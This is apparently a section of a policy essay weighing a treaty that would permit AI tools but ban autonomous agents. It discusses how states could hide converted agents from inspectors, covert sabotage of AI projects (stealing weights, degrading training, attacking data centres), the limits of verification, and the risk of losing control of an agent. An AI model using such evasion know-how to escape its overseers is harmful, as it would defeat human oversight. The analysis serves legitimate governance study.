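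Matching would be worse after a false alarm, because a government that converts its tools into agents on a wrong suspicion becomes the first real violator and gives its rival good grounds to do the same. Scher and colleagues recognise a similar danger in their own agreement, since leaders may someday have to weigh the risk that a covert project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. To keep matching from ending a tool-only rule, the parties could agree beforehand that any matching agents would be few, supervised and temporary, though it is doubtful that governments would give them up afterwards.

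### Sabotage and force

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states will break AI treaties unless they fear force. They describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modelled on nuclear mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the others through AI should expect them to disable its project before it succeeds. They claim that the great powers are already in this situation, because AI projects are easy to spy on and hard to defend. Their argument concerns bids for dominance through superintelligence rather than violations of a tool-only rule.

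Their example of an escalation ladder has five levels:

- Espionage against a developer's staff, devices and communications.
- Covert sabotage, such as stealing model weights, degrading training or making chips fail more often.
- Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants.
- Physical attacks on the same targets.
- Wider hostilities, including threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

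*Superintelligence Strategy* compares covert sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm aimed at Iran's nuclear enrichment programme. To limit the damage if deterrence fails, it recommends that states build data centres far from cities and make clear in advance how they would escalate. It also argues that the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections, since a state could protect its ordinary AI services by showing that they were harmless.

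The MIRI draft would use force more sparingly. If diplomacy and sanctions failed, coalition members could escalate to other ways to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the development of superintelligence. The authors acknowledge that inspections don't prevent a country from cheating openly, and that leaving AI chips in existence might make the breakout time short, but they are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the agreement would stop rogue states. They argue that the danger would create this political will, because leaders who thought superintelligence might kill everyone would treat disabling a project as self-defence, and a violator would know it.

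Both proposals depend on finding the right target. Hendrycks and colleagues reasonably point out that the largest projects use huge data centres, which would take years and perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars to put underground. But a few hundred chips running a secret agent would fit in an ordinary basement. A converted tool might share a building with services that millions of people use, so an attack on the building would harm those people while copies of the weights survived elsewhere.

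The paper also rejects a voluntary halt to AI development, partly because nobody can verify it, yet it relies on espionage to find the projects that deserve sabotage. If spies can identify a secret project well enough to sabotage it, their evidence could also support a treaty. If they can't, a secret project could escape sabotage much as it could escape the treaty.

Attacking a project would also be far more dangerous than inspecting it. With the earlier figures, a state that attacked after a single alarm would hit an honest target three times in four. Even an attack on a state that was breaking the rule could start a war, because the victim might retaliate against the attacker's data centres or other targets, and the states most likely to build a powerful agent have nuclear weapons. A government that expected sabotage might rush its project or scatter copies of the agent, which would make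 both detection and control harder. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise some of these risks. They want states to agree on the ladder so that nobody misreads an attack, and they list defining escalation thresholds among the problems that have no clean technical solution.

Secret sabotage can also fail to deter cheating. Training runs often fail for innocent reasons, so a saboteur can hide its role and keep diplomatic trouble to a minimum. But a government that blames its own engineers for the failure doesn't learn that cheating carries a penalty. Revealing the sabotage would make the penalty clear but raise the risk of retaliation.

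Threats of force are also hard to believe when the violation is small. A government might risk a war to stop a project it thought could end humanity, but nobody expects it to bomb a data centre over a few agents that write reports. A violator could therefore start with those and expand gradually, betting that no single step would be worth a war. To deter this, governments would need penalties small enough that they would use them on the first few agents, such as an extra inspection at the violator's expense or a temporary cut in its supply of chips.

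## Whether weak verification makes the rule pointless

Inspectors would miss many violations of a tool-only rule, and governments might do little about the rest. Critics of arms control have long argued that a treaty with these weaknesses is worse than none. They say that honest parties fall behind, everyone relaxes too much, the most dangerous actors ignore the rule, and governments won't sign what they can't check. The fourth argument is the hardest to answer. The first three are weaker than they look, because critics seldom consider what would happen without a rule.

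### The honest fall behind

Spring (1999), in the Heritage Foundation paper *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, warned that a ban on nuclear tests would "only disarm the states that honor it". The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* makes the same complaint about an AI treaty. It argues that because cyberattacks are already common, no sane leader would give up advanced security tools and trust others to punish an attacker. A tool-only rule partly answers this complaint, because defenders could keep tools that find security holes. But they would lose agents that find and fix holes overnight, while attackers who ignored the rule would keep theirs.

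People who call such a rule pointless are often objecting to a unilateral pause, which few people propose. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a supporter of a pause gets exasperated with an opponent who keeps assuming that only America would stop. The supporter does consider it fair to object that China might secretly cheat on a joint agreement.

A blogger develops that objection for superintelligence in *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*. Agreements usually last because each party expects to deal with the others for years, so future cooperation is worth more than a quick gain from cheating. If the first party to reach some level of AI can shut out everyone else, there may be no future dealings to protect. The blogger adds that a government can't know how likely its rival is to cheat, so it should choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret,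 where regret is the gap between what it got and the best it could have got.

Suppose a country would lose 100 if it complied and a rival secretly succeeded, and 20 if it cheated and got caught. Its worst regret is 100 if it complies and 20 if it cheats, so it would cheat to minimize its worst regret. But a country that builds a powerful agent may also lose control of it. If it would lose 200 that way, it would minimize its worst regret by complying. A commenter raised this risk, and the blogger replied that outsiders still couldn't tell whether a rival's computers were doing safety research or cheating. That is true, but the result of the calculation still depends on which disasters it includes.

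The blogger is right that obeying alone may be the worst position for a country. An honest country can leave once it has evidence of cheating, but the National Institute for Public Policy thinks the United States tends to keep complying long after its opponents have stopped. If so, a tool-only rule could expire every few years unless the parties renewed it, so that staying in would require a decision. However, the rule could then collapse each time it came up for renewal.

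### A clean report can reassure too much

Spring thought elaborate verification could make matters worse, because people would assume inspectors catch cheats and would treat a lack of evidence as proof of compliance. He cited recent newspaper reports that American intelligence couldn't tell whether Russia had secretly tested a nuclear device on 8 September 1999.

Krass, who favoured arms control, saw a similar danger. In his SIPRI book he says that verification must both deter cheating and build confidence, but that these aims can conflict. Trying to catch every violation causes more false alarms, while trying too hard to reassure leads to complacency and tempts the parties to stretch the rules.

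How much a clean report should reassure anybody depends on how good the inspectors are. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is running a secret agent, and inspectors then search and find nothing:

| Chance that inspectors would have found an agent | Remaining chance that there is one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18% |
| 30% | 15% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 2% |

A clean report from weak inspectors should change very little. But politicians may treat the 15% as zero, and those who need a legislature to ratify the rule have a reason to encourage this mistake. Publishing the inspectors' success rate in trials would help, as long as governments also kept up their spying and their defences against cyberattack.

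MIRI's researcher discusses another precaution, a closely supervised project that would use only as many chips as a covert one might have, to learn what a violator could achieve. He sometimes sees this as ordinary security testing and sometimes as chasing "a ghost off of a cliff". Under a tool-only rule, the project would have to build the kind of agent the rule forbids.

Spring also blames complacency for America's naval decline after the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which limited battleships. Other powers kept building cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and by 1930 the United States had lost its overall parity with Britain and its superiority over Japan. Better inspection wouldn't have helped, because those ships were legal. Complacency is a problem for treaties whether their verification is weak or strong.

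### The worst actors ignore the rule

The Free Beacon points out that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty began, and that the treaty did not deter North Korea or Pakistan. It gives American promises to defend allies more credit than the treaty. The National Institute for Public Policy argues that hostile states won't limit capabilities they consider critical to their political goals.

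Three of those four countries, India, Israel and Pakistan, never joined the treaty, so they show the limits of its membership more than of its inspections. The count also doesn't measure how many countries would have the bomb without the treaty. Even hostile governments can sometimes be influenced. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, note that Saddam Hussein's Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Sanctions and the threat of attack probably did more than inspectors to cause the suspension, but the inspectors were part of a policy that restrained a very hostile government for several years.

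The blogger also worries that a pause favours the reckless, because cautious people obey it and people who cut corners carry on. Suppose that without a rule, 50 groups would build agents, and 5 of them are reckless. If only the 45 cautious groups obey the rule, the reckless share of builders rises from 10% to 100%, but the number of reckless builders stays at 5. The rule makes things worse only if those 5 become more dangerous when the others stop. They might, because a reckless group that would have finished behind the cautious ones could now be the first to build an agent.

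A commenter on MIRI's proposal asked how anybody would stop a Latin American drug cartel, which has plenty of money, an interest in unusual weapons and no fear of sanctions. A researcher replied that governments would crack down on chip smuggling, that few people know how to build leading AI systems, and that most of them would face strong social pressure not to help. Cartels also wouldn't find many cheap, unwanted chips, because existing chips would stay in legal use. This would apply even more under a tool-only rule. In a separate post, MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could make an agreement work even if some countries didn't join.

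These replies rely on denial, which works even on people who don't fear punishment. But they are about building a new leading system. A cartel could run a downloaded agent on a few dozen chips, and no plausible rule would prevent that.

### States won't sign what they can't check

The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* asks whether Washington would accept an AI freeze if it couldn't confirm that Beijing was honouring it. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) thinks a pact is possible without trust, but only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Letting in more inspectors is the obvious way to provide that confidence, but governments very often refuse.

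Coe and Vaynman explain the refusal with a model of two states, one that might arm and one that would monitor it. Monitoring has to reveal enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. If no level of access meets both conditions, the two can't make a deal, even though both would gain from avoiding an arms race.

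Suppose that under a tool-only rule the United States needs a 60% chance of detecting secret Chinese AI agents, and that this requires examining the code and query records in China's data centres. If China thinks that any access giving the United States more than a 40% chance would also let American spies copy its models or plan attacks, no level of inspection satisfies both countries.

In the model, a deal is always possible when inspections don't expose other secrets, however tempting it is to cheat. With enough access, the monitoring state would notice a violation at once and could respond as well as it could without a deal, so it would risk nothing by signing. This result is less encouraging for a tool-only rule, because nobody yet knows how to monitor software that well, no matter how much access inspectors have.

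The historical cases support the theory fairly well. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors wanted to enter Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question staff of the office that had concealed his weapons programmes. But he lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him from assassination. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Iraq therefore obstructed inspectors even after it had suspended its programmes. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the lack of reassurance contributed to the 2003 war.

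Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of armies and air forces partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. The navy minister did not want anyone to see the "bareness of the cupboard", since France was relying on Britain's promise to protect it. The great powers still managed to limit battleships without inspectors, because spies and newspapers could follow the construction of such large ships.

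Krass and others blamed failed negotiations more on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that politicians can't satisfy hawks at home because inspections strict enough to satisfy them would usually expose too much.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examine which technologies suffer most from this problem. They classify 24 technologies by how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and by how widely armed forces and businesses use them. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology has few uses, so inspectors in a reactor learn little about a country's other forces. Ships have many uses, but a warship is easy to recognise. Technologies that are both widely used and hard to tell apart in this way fall into a "dead zone", where inspections intrusive enough to work would reveal too much about everything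 else. Vaynman and Volpe put five technologies there: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970.

Space technology shows how negotiations fail in the dead zone. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Americans refused but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify that the shuttle was harmless. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

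Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the same zone. They don't discuss a tool-only rule, but general agents seem to fit the description at least as well, because agents are hard to tell from tools and the data centre that inspectors want to examine may serve a bank, a hospital and an intelligence service.

The one agreement they found in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, the sceptics' best case. It bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectorate, and a fermenter that makes vaccines or beer can also make biological weapons. According to Spring, the Soviet Union violated it at will, and Iraq built a biological arsenal that years of UN inspections never fully accounted for. Daley reports that talks on adding a verification system failed, partly over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls. Governments signed this ban without being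 able to check it, which seems to count against the fourth argument, but the United States gave up little by signing because Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in 1969. The convention suggests that governments will accept an unverifiable ban on something they have decided they don't need, and few governments think that about AI agents. Nobody knows how many more countries would have built biological weapons without it.

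Daley claims that better monitoring technology can make agreement harder. Software that finds a forbidden training run in a country's records can also reveal how often the country's laboratories run experiments, how reliable its computers are and how quickly it could mobilise them. An adversary can store the records and analyse them again with better software in ten years. A government that fears this will hand over less, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement then use this doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying.

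Suppose a government shares ten kinds of records, giving inspectors a 40% chance of detecting a violation. Better software raises the chance to 60% but also reveals military secrets, so the government cuts the list to four kinds and the chance falls to 30%. These numbers are invented, and Daley gives no case where this has happened. Coe and Vaynman expect the opposite from one kind of technology, since satellites made agreements possible in the 1970s by letting each side watch the other without permission. The two claims can both be right, because inspectors can use satellite images to count data centres but not to tell whether a tool has been converted into an agent. A tool-only rule would therefore depend heavily on the shared records that Daley worries about.

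### Checking compliance without exposing secrets

Negotiators have sometimes avoided this problem by asking for less access. For the INF Treaty, the United States dropped its demand for inspections anywhere at any time and accepted continuous access to one missile factory, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. An equivalent device for AI would report only whether a data centre was running an agent. However, there is no agreed test for an agent, whereas the missile sensor's designers knew what a banned missile looked like.

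Daley wants monitoring to be "filterable", which means the inspected party can verify what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks in six narrow verification tasks. But Daley says they haven't shown that this would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state, and no filter can stop intelligence agencies from combining the results with what they learn elsewhere.

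Coe and Vaynman accept that a neutral inspectorate could solve the problem in principle by seeing everything and reporting only whether a country was complying. In practice, each side would have to believe that the inspectors were impartial and that the other side's spies hadn't infiltrated them. After Iraq, a government would have good reason to fear infiltration.

Governments could also make the forbidden technology easier to recognise. In the early 1960s, civilian and military rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, and the Soviets rejected the inspections that would have allowed others to tell them apart. By the early 1970s, missiles were in underground silos and space rockets had grown larger, so American intelligence could distinguish them and the United States stopped asking for inspections. A tool-only rule might require developers to run tools in data centres that were physically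 unable to store an agent's long-term memory or connect it to the outside world. That would make many tools less useful, and it would not stop developers from running agents on chips elsewhere.

A more drastic remedy is to ban more. Coe and Vaynman suggest in a footnote that the powers between the wars could have banned all motor vehicles, which would have made mechanised armies easy to rule out but badly hurt everyone else. Krass argues that a total freeze on nuclear weapons would be easy to verify, but that once it allowed governments to replace old weapons, factories would keep working and ambiguous activity would return. A tool-only rule has this weakness from the start because it permits AI tools. Forbidding the tools that are easiest to convert into agents would simplify inspection, but it would also give up many of the benefits that make the rule acceptable.

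Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour instead of possession. For example, governments might forbid agents to break into other people's computers and punish the owners of agents that do. Outsiders can often observe an attack without inspecting the attacker's laboratory. But governments could respond only after the damage, and the rule would not cover an agent that only designs weapons or better agents.

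IPG-Journal's *Kein Wille, keine Kontrolle*, a German article on AI weapons, argues that the main obstacle is a lack of political will rather than inspection. It suggests that countries could submit only their riskiest models for testing, just as New START, which expired in February 2026, opened only part of the American and Russian arsenals to inspection. Partial inspection can be worthwhile, but a violator wouldn't submit a secret agent for testing.

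Political will is also scarce. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technology. The article recommends that each side try to learn what the other fears and how it is responding, rather than negotiate a grand bargain. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes the dialogue announced that September as a confidence-building measure because it has no verification or enforcement. Such talks might eventually make inspections less frightening, but they don't limit agents now.

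### The world without the rule

A useful test of the rule is whether the world would be safer with it, including its undetected violations, than without it. Critics usually ask instead whether a developer could evade it. One could, just as people can evade taxes, but that doesn't settle whether the rule is worth having.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of disaster over the next decade if there is no rule. A disaster might be people losing control of an agent, or one country using agents to dominate the others. If everybody obeys a tool-only rule, the risk is 5%. If somebody secretly violates it, the risk is 30%, which is higher than without a rule because nobody else has agents or expects the violator to have them. All these numbers are invented. If q is the chance of undetected cheating, the risk with the rule is

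30% × q + 5% × (1 − q)

This is below 20% as long as q is below 60%. More generally, the rule helps when

q < (N − C) / (V − C)

where N is the risk with no rule, C the risk with full compliance and V the risk with a secret violator. Other numbers give very different answers:

| Assumption | N | C | V | Rule helps if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20% | 5% | 30% | 60% |
| A secret violator is no worse than an open race | 20% | 5% | 20% | 100% |
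| Tools are dangerous too | 20% | 15% | 30% | 33% |
| A secret violator is extremely dangerous | 20% | 5% | 80% | 20% |
| An open race isn't very dangerous | 8% | 5% | 30% | 12% |
| An open race isn't very dangerous, but a secret violator is | 8% | 5% | 80% | 4% |

The sceptics are clearly right about the last row, since no verification system is likely to keep undetected cheating below 4%. Counting the useful work that agents would have done also strengthens their case. If losing that work is as bad as adding 5 percentage points of risk, the threshold in the starting case falls from 60% to 40%.

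The chance q depends on both how likely anybody is to cheat and how often inspectors stop them in time. If there is a 50% chance that somebody tries, and inspectors would catch and stop 30% of attempts in time, q is 35% and the rule helps in the starting case. If somebody is certain to try, q is 70% and the rule does harm. A 30% detection rate deters only violators who would gain less from succeeding than about 43% of what they would lose if caught, so attempts would have to be rare for other reasons, such as fear of agents or satisfaction with tools. q also rises with the number of possible cheaters. If ten states and companies each have an independent 5% chance of cheating undetected, q is 40%, and with twenty it is 64%.

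The rule might collapse even if inspectors catch a violator. Suppose there is a 20% chance that they catch one and the rule then collapses, which returns the risk to 20%. For the rule to reduce the risk, the chance of undetected cheating has to be below 48% instead of 60%.

Washington and Beijing could calculate different thresholds for the same rule, because each may count its rival's dominance as a disaster and its own as a success. Both would want to sign only if the chance of undetected cheating was below the lower threshold.

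The rows in the table differ mostly in how dangerous they take AI agents to be, especially in how much worse a secret agent would be than an open race. Better evidence about inspection would narrow the range for q, but it couldn't show which row is right.

### What a rule does without catching anyone

Most of today's agents come from companies that want to sell them. A ban would stop this business even if inspectors never found a secret project, because a company can't hide a product it sells widely. Any customer, rival or journalist could report an agent they saw advertised.

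A covert developer also works under handicaps. It can't advertise jobs, raise money from ordinary investors, publish its methods for others to correct, or learn from the complaints of millions of users. It has to use few enough chips and staff to hide them, and it can't test its agent freely on the internet, where the agent might reveal the project. The rule would also cut off much of the help that open companies now provide by publishing research and releasing models.

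Suppose that without the rule, ten companies would openly develop advanced agents, each with a 3% chance a year of causing a disaster. If those chances are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 26% a year. Suppose the rule leaves only a single secret project. Even if secrecy made it four times as dangerous as an open one, the risk would be 12% a year. It would have to be almost nine times as dangerous before the rule increased the overall risk. Someone who believes that the first sole owner of an agent could dominate everybody else may find a multiple that large plausible, but people worried mainly about accidents have less reason to.

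These handicaps might add years to a hidden project to train an agent better than any that exists, but they would hardly slow down conversion. In that case, the rule would mainly limit what the owner could do with the agent afterwards.

The naval treaties show both the value and the limits of a rule like this. Coe and Vaynman credit them with reducing spending on large warships for more than a decade, though they didn't prevent an arms race or a world war. Spring is also right to complain about cruisers and submarines, because the powers moved their efforts to ships the treaty didn't limit. AI companies would probably move to products the rule didn't limit. One might sell a tool that plans every step of a project and asks an employee to click "approve" a thousand times a day. The employee could still stop the tool, but much of the rule's purpose would be defeated.

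### When a leading state cheats

A powerful government avoids many of these handicaps. It can fund a project that has no customers, assign scientists to it and run it in military data centres that other countries already expect to be secret. Coe and Vaynman put the world's military spending at $2.7 trillion in 2016, so a covert project costing $10 billion would hardly strain a great power's budget.

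Inspectors would probably have the least access to the sites where a secret agent project was most likely. The nuclear deal with Iran let inspectors monitor reactors and enrichment plants but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a weapon. Coe and Vaynman defend this gap because access to the bases could have helped the United States choose targets, and Iran might have refused any deal that included the bases. If a tool-only rule had similar terms, inspectors could monitor commercial data centres but not classified ones.

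A government that cheated on the rule would probably still enforce it against most of its own companies, if only to keep up appearances. It would then lose the revenue, testing and new ideas that a commercial agent industry would have provided. But it could hire the engineers whom the rule had put out of work, and its classified project would face none of the public scrutiny that companies do.

In the formula, a secret violation is more dangerous when the violator is a leading state. If V rises from 30% to 50%, the rule helps only when undetected cheating is less likely than 33%. But that state and its rivals would presumably build agents without the rule too. If that race carried a 35% risk instead of 20%, the threshold would rise to 67%. Only the extra danger that comes from surprise and from nobody else having an agent should therefore count against the rule.

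Governments could reduce that extra danger by letting each leading state keep a few declared agents under joint supervision. As with limits on nuclear weapons, monitoring could then be looser, because one hidden agent would matter less. But inspectors would have to count copies of software, whereas under a complete ban a single confirmed agent proves a violation. The governments most able to build dangerous agents would also no longer be under a tool-only rule.
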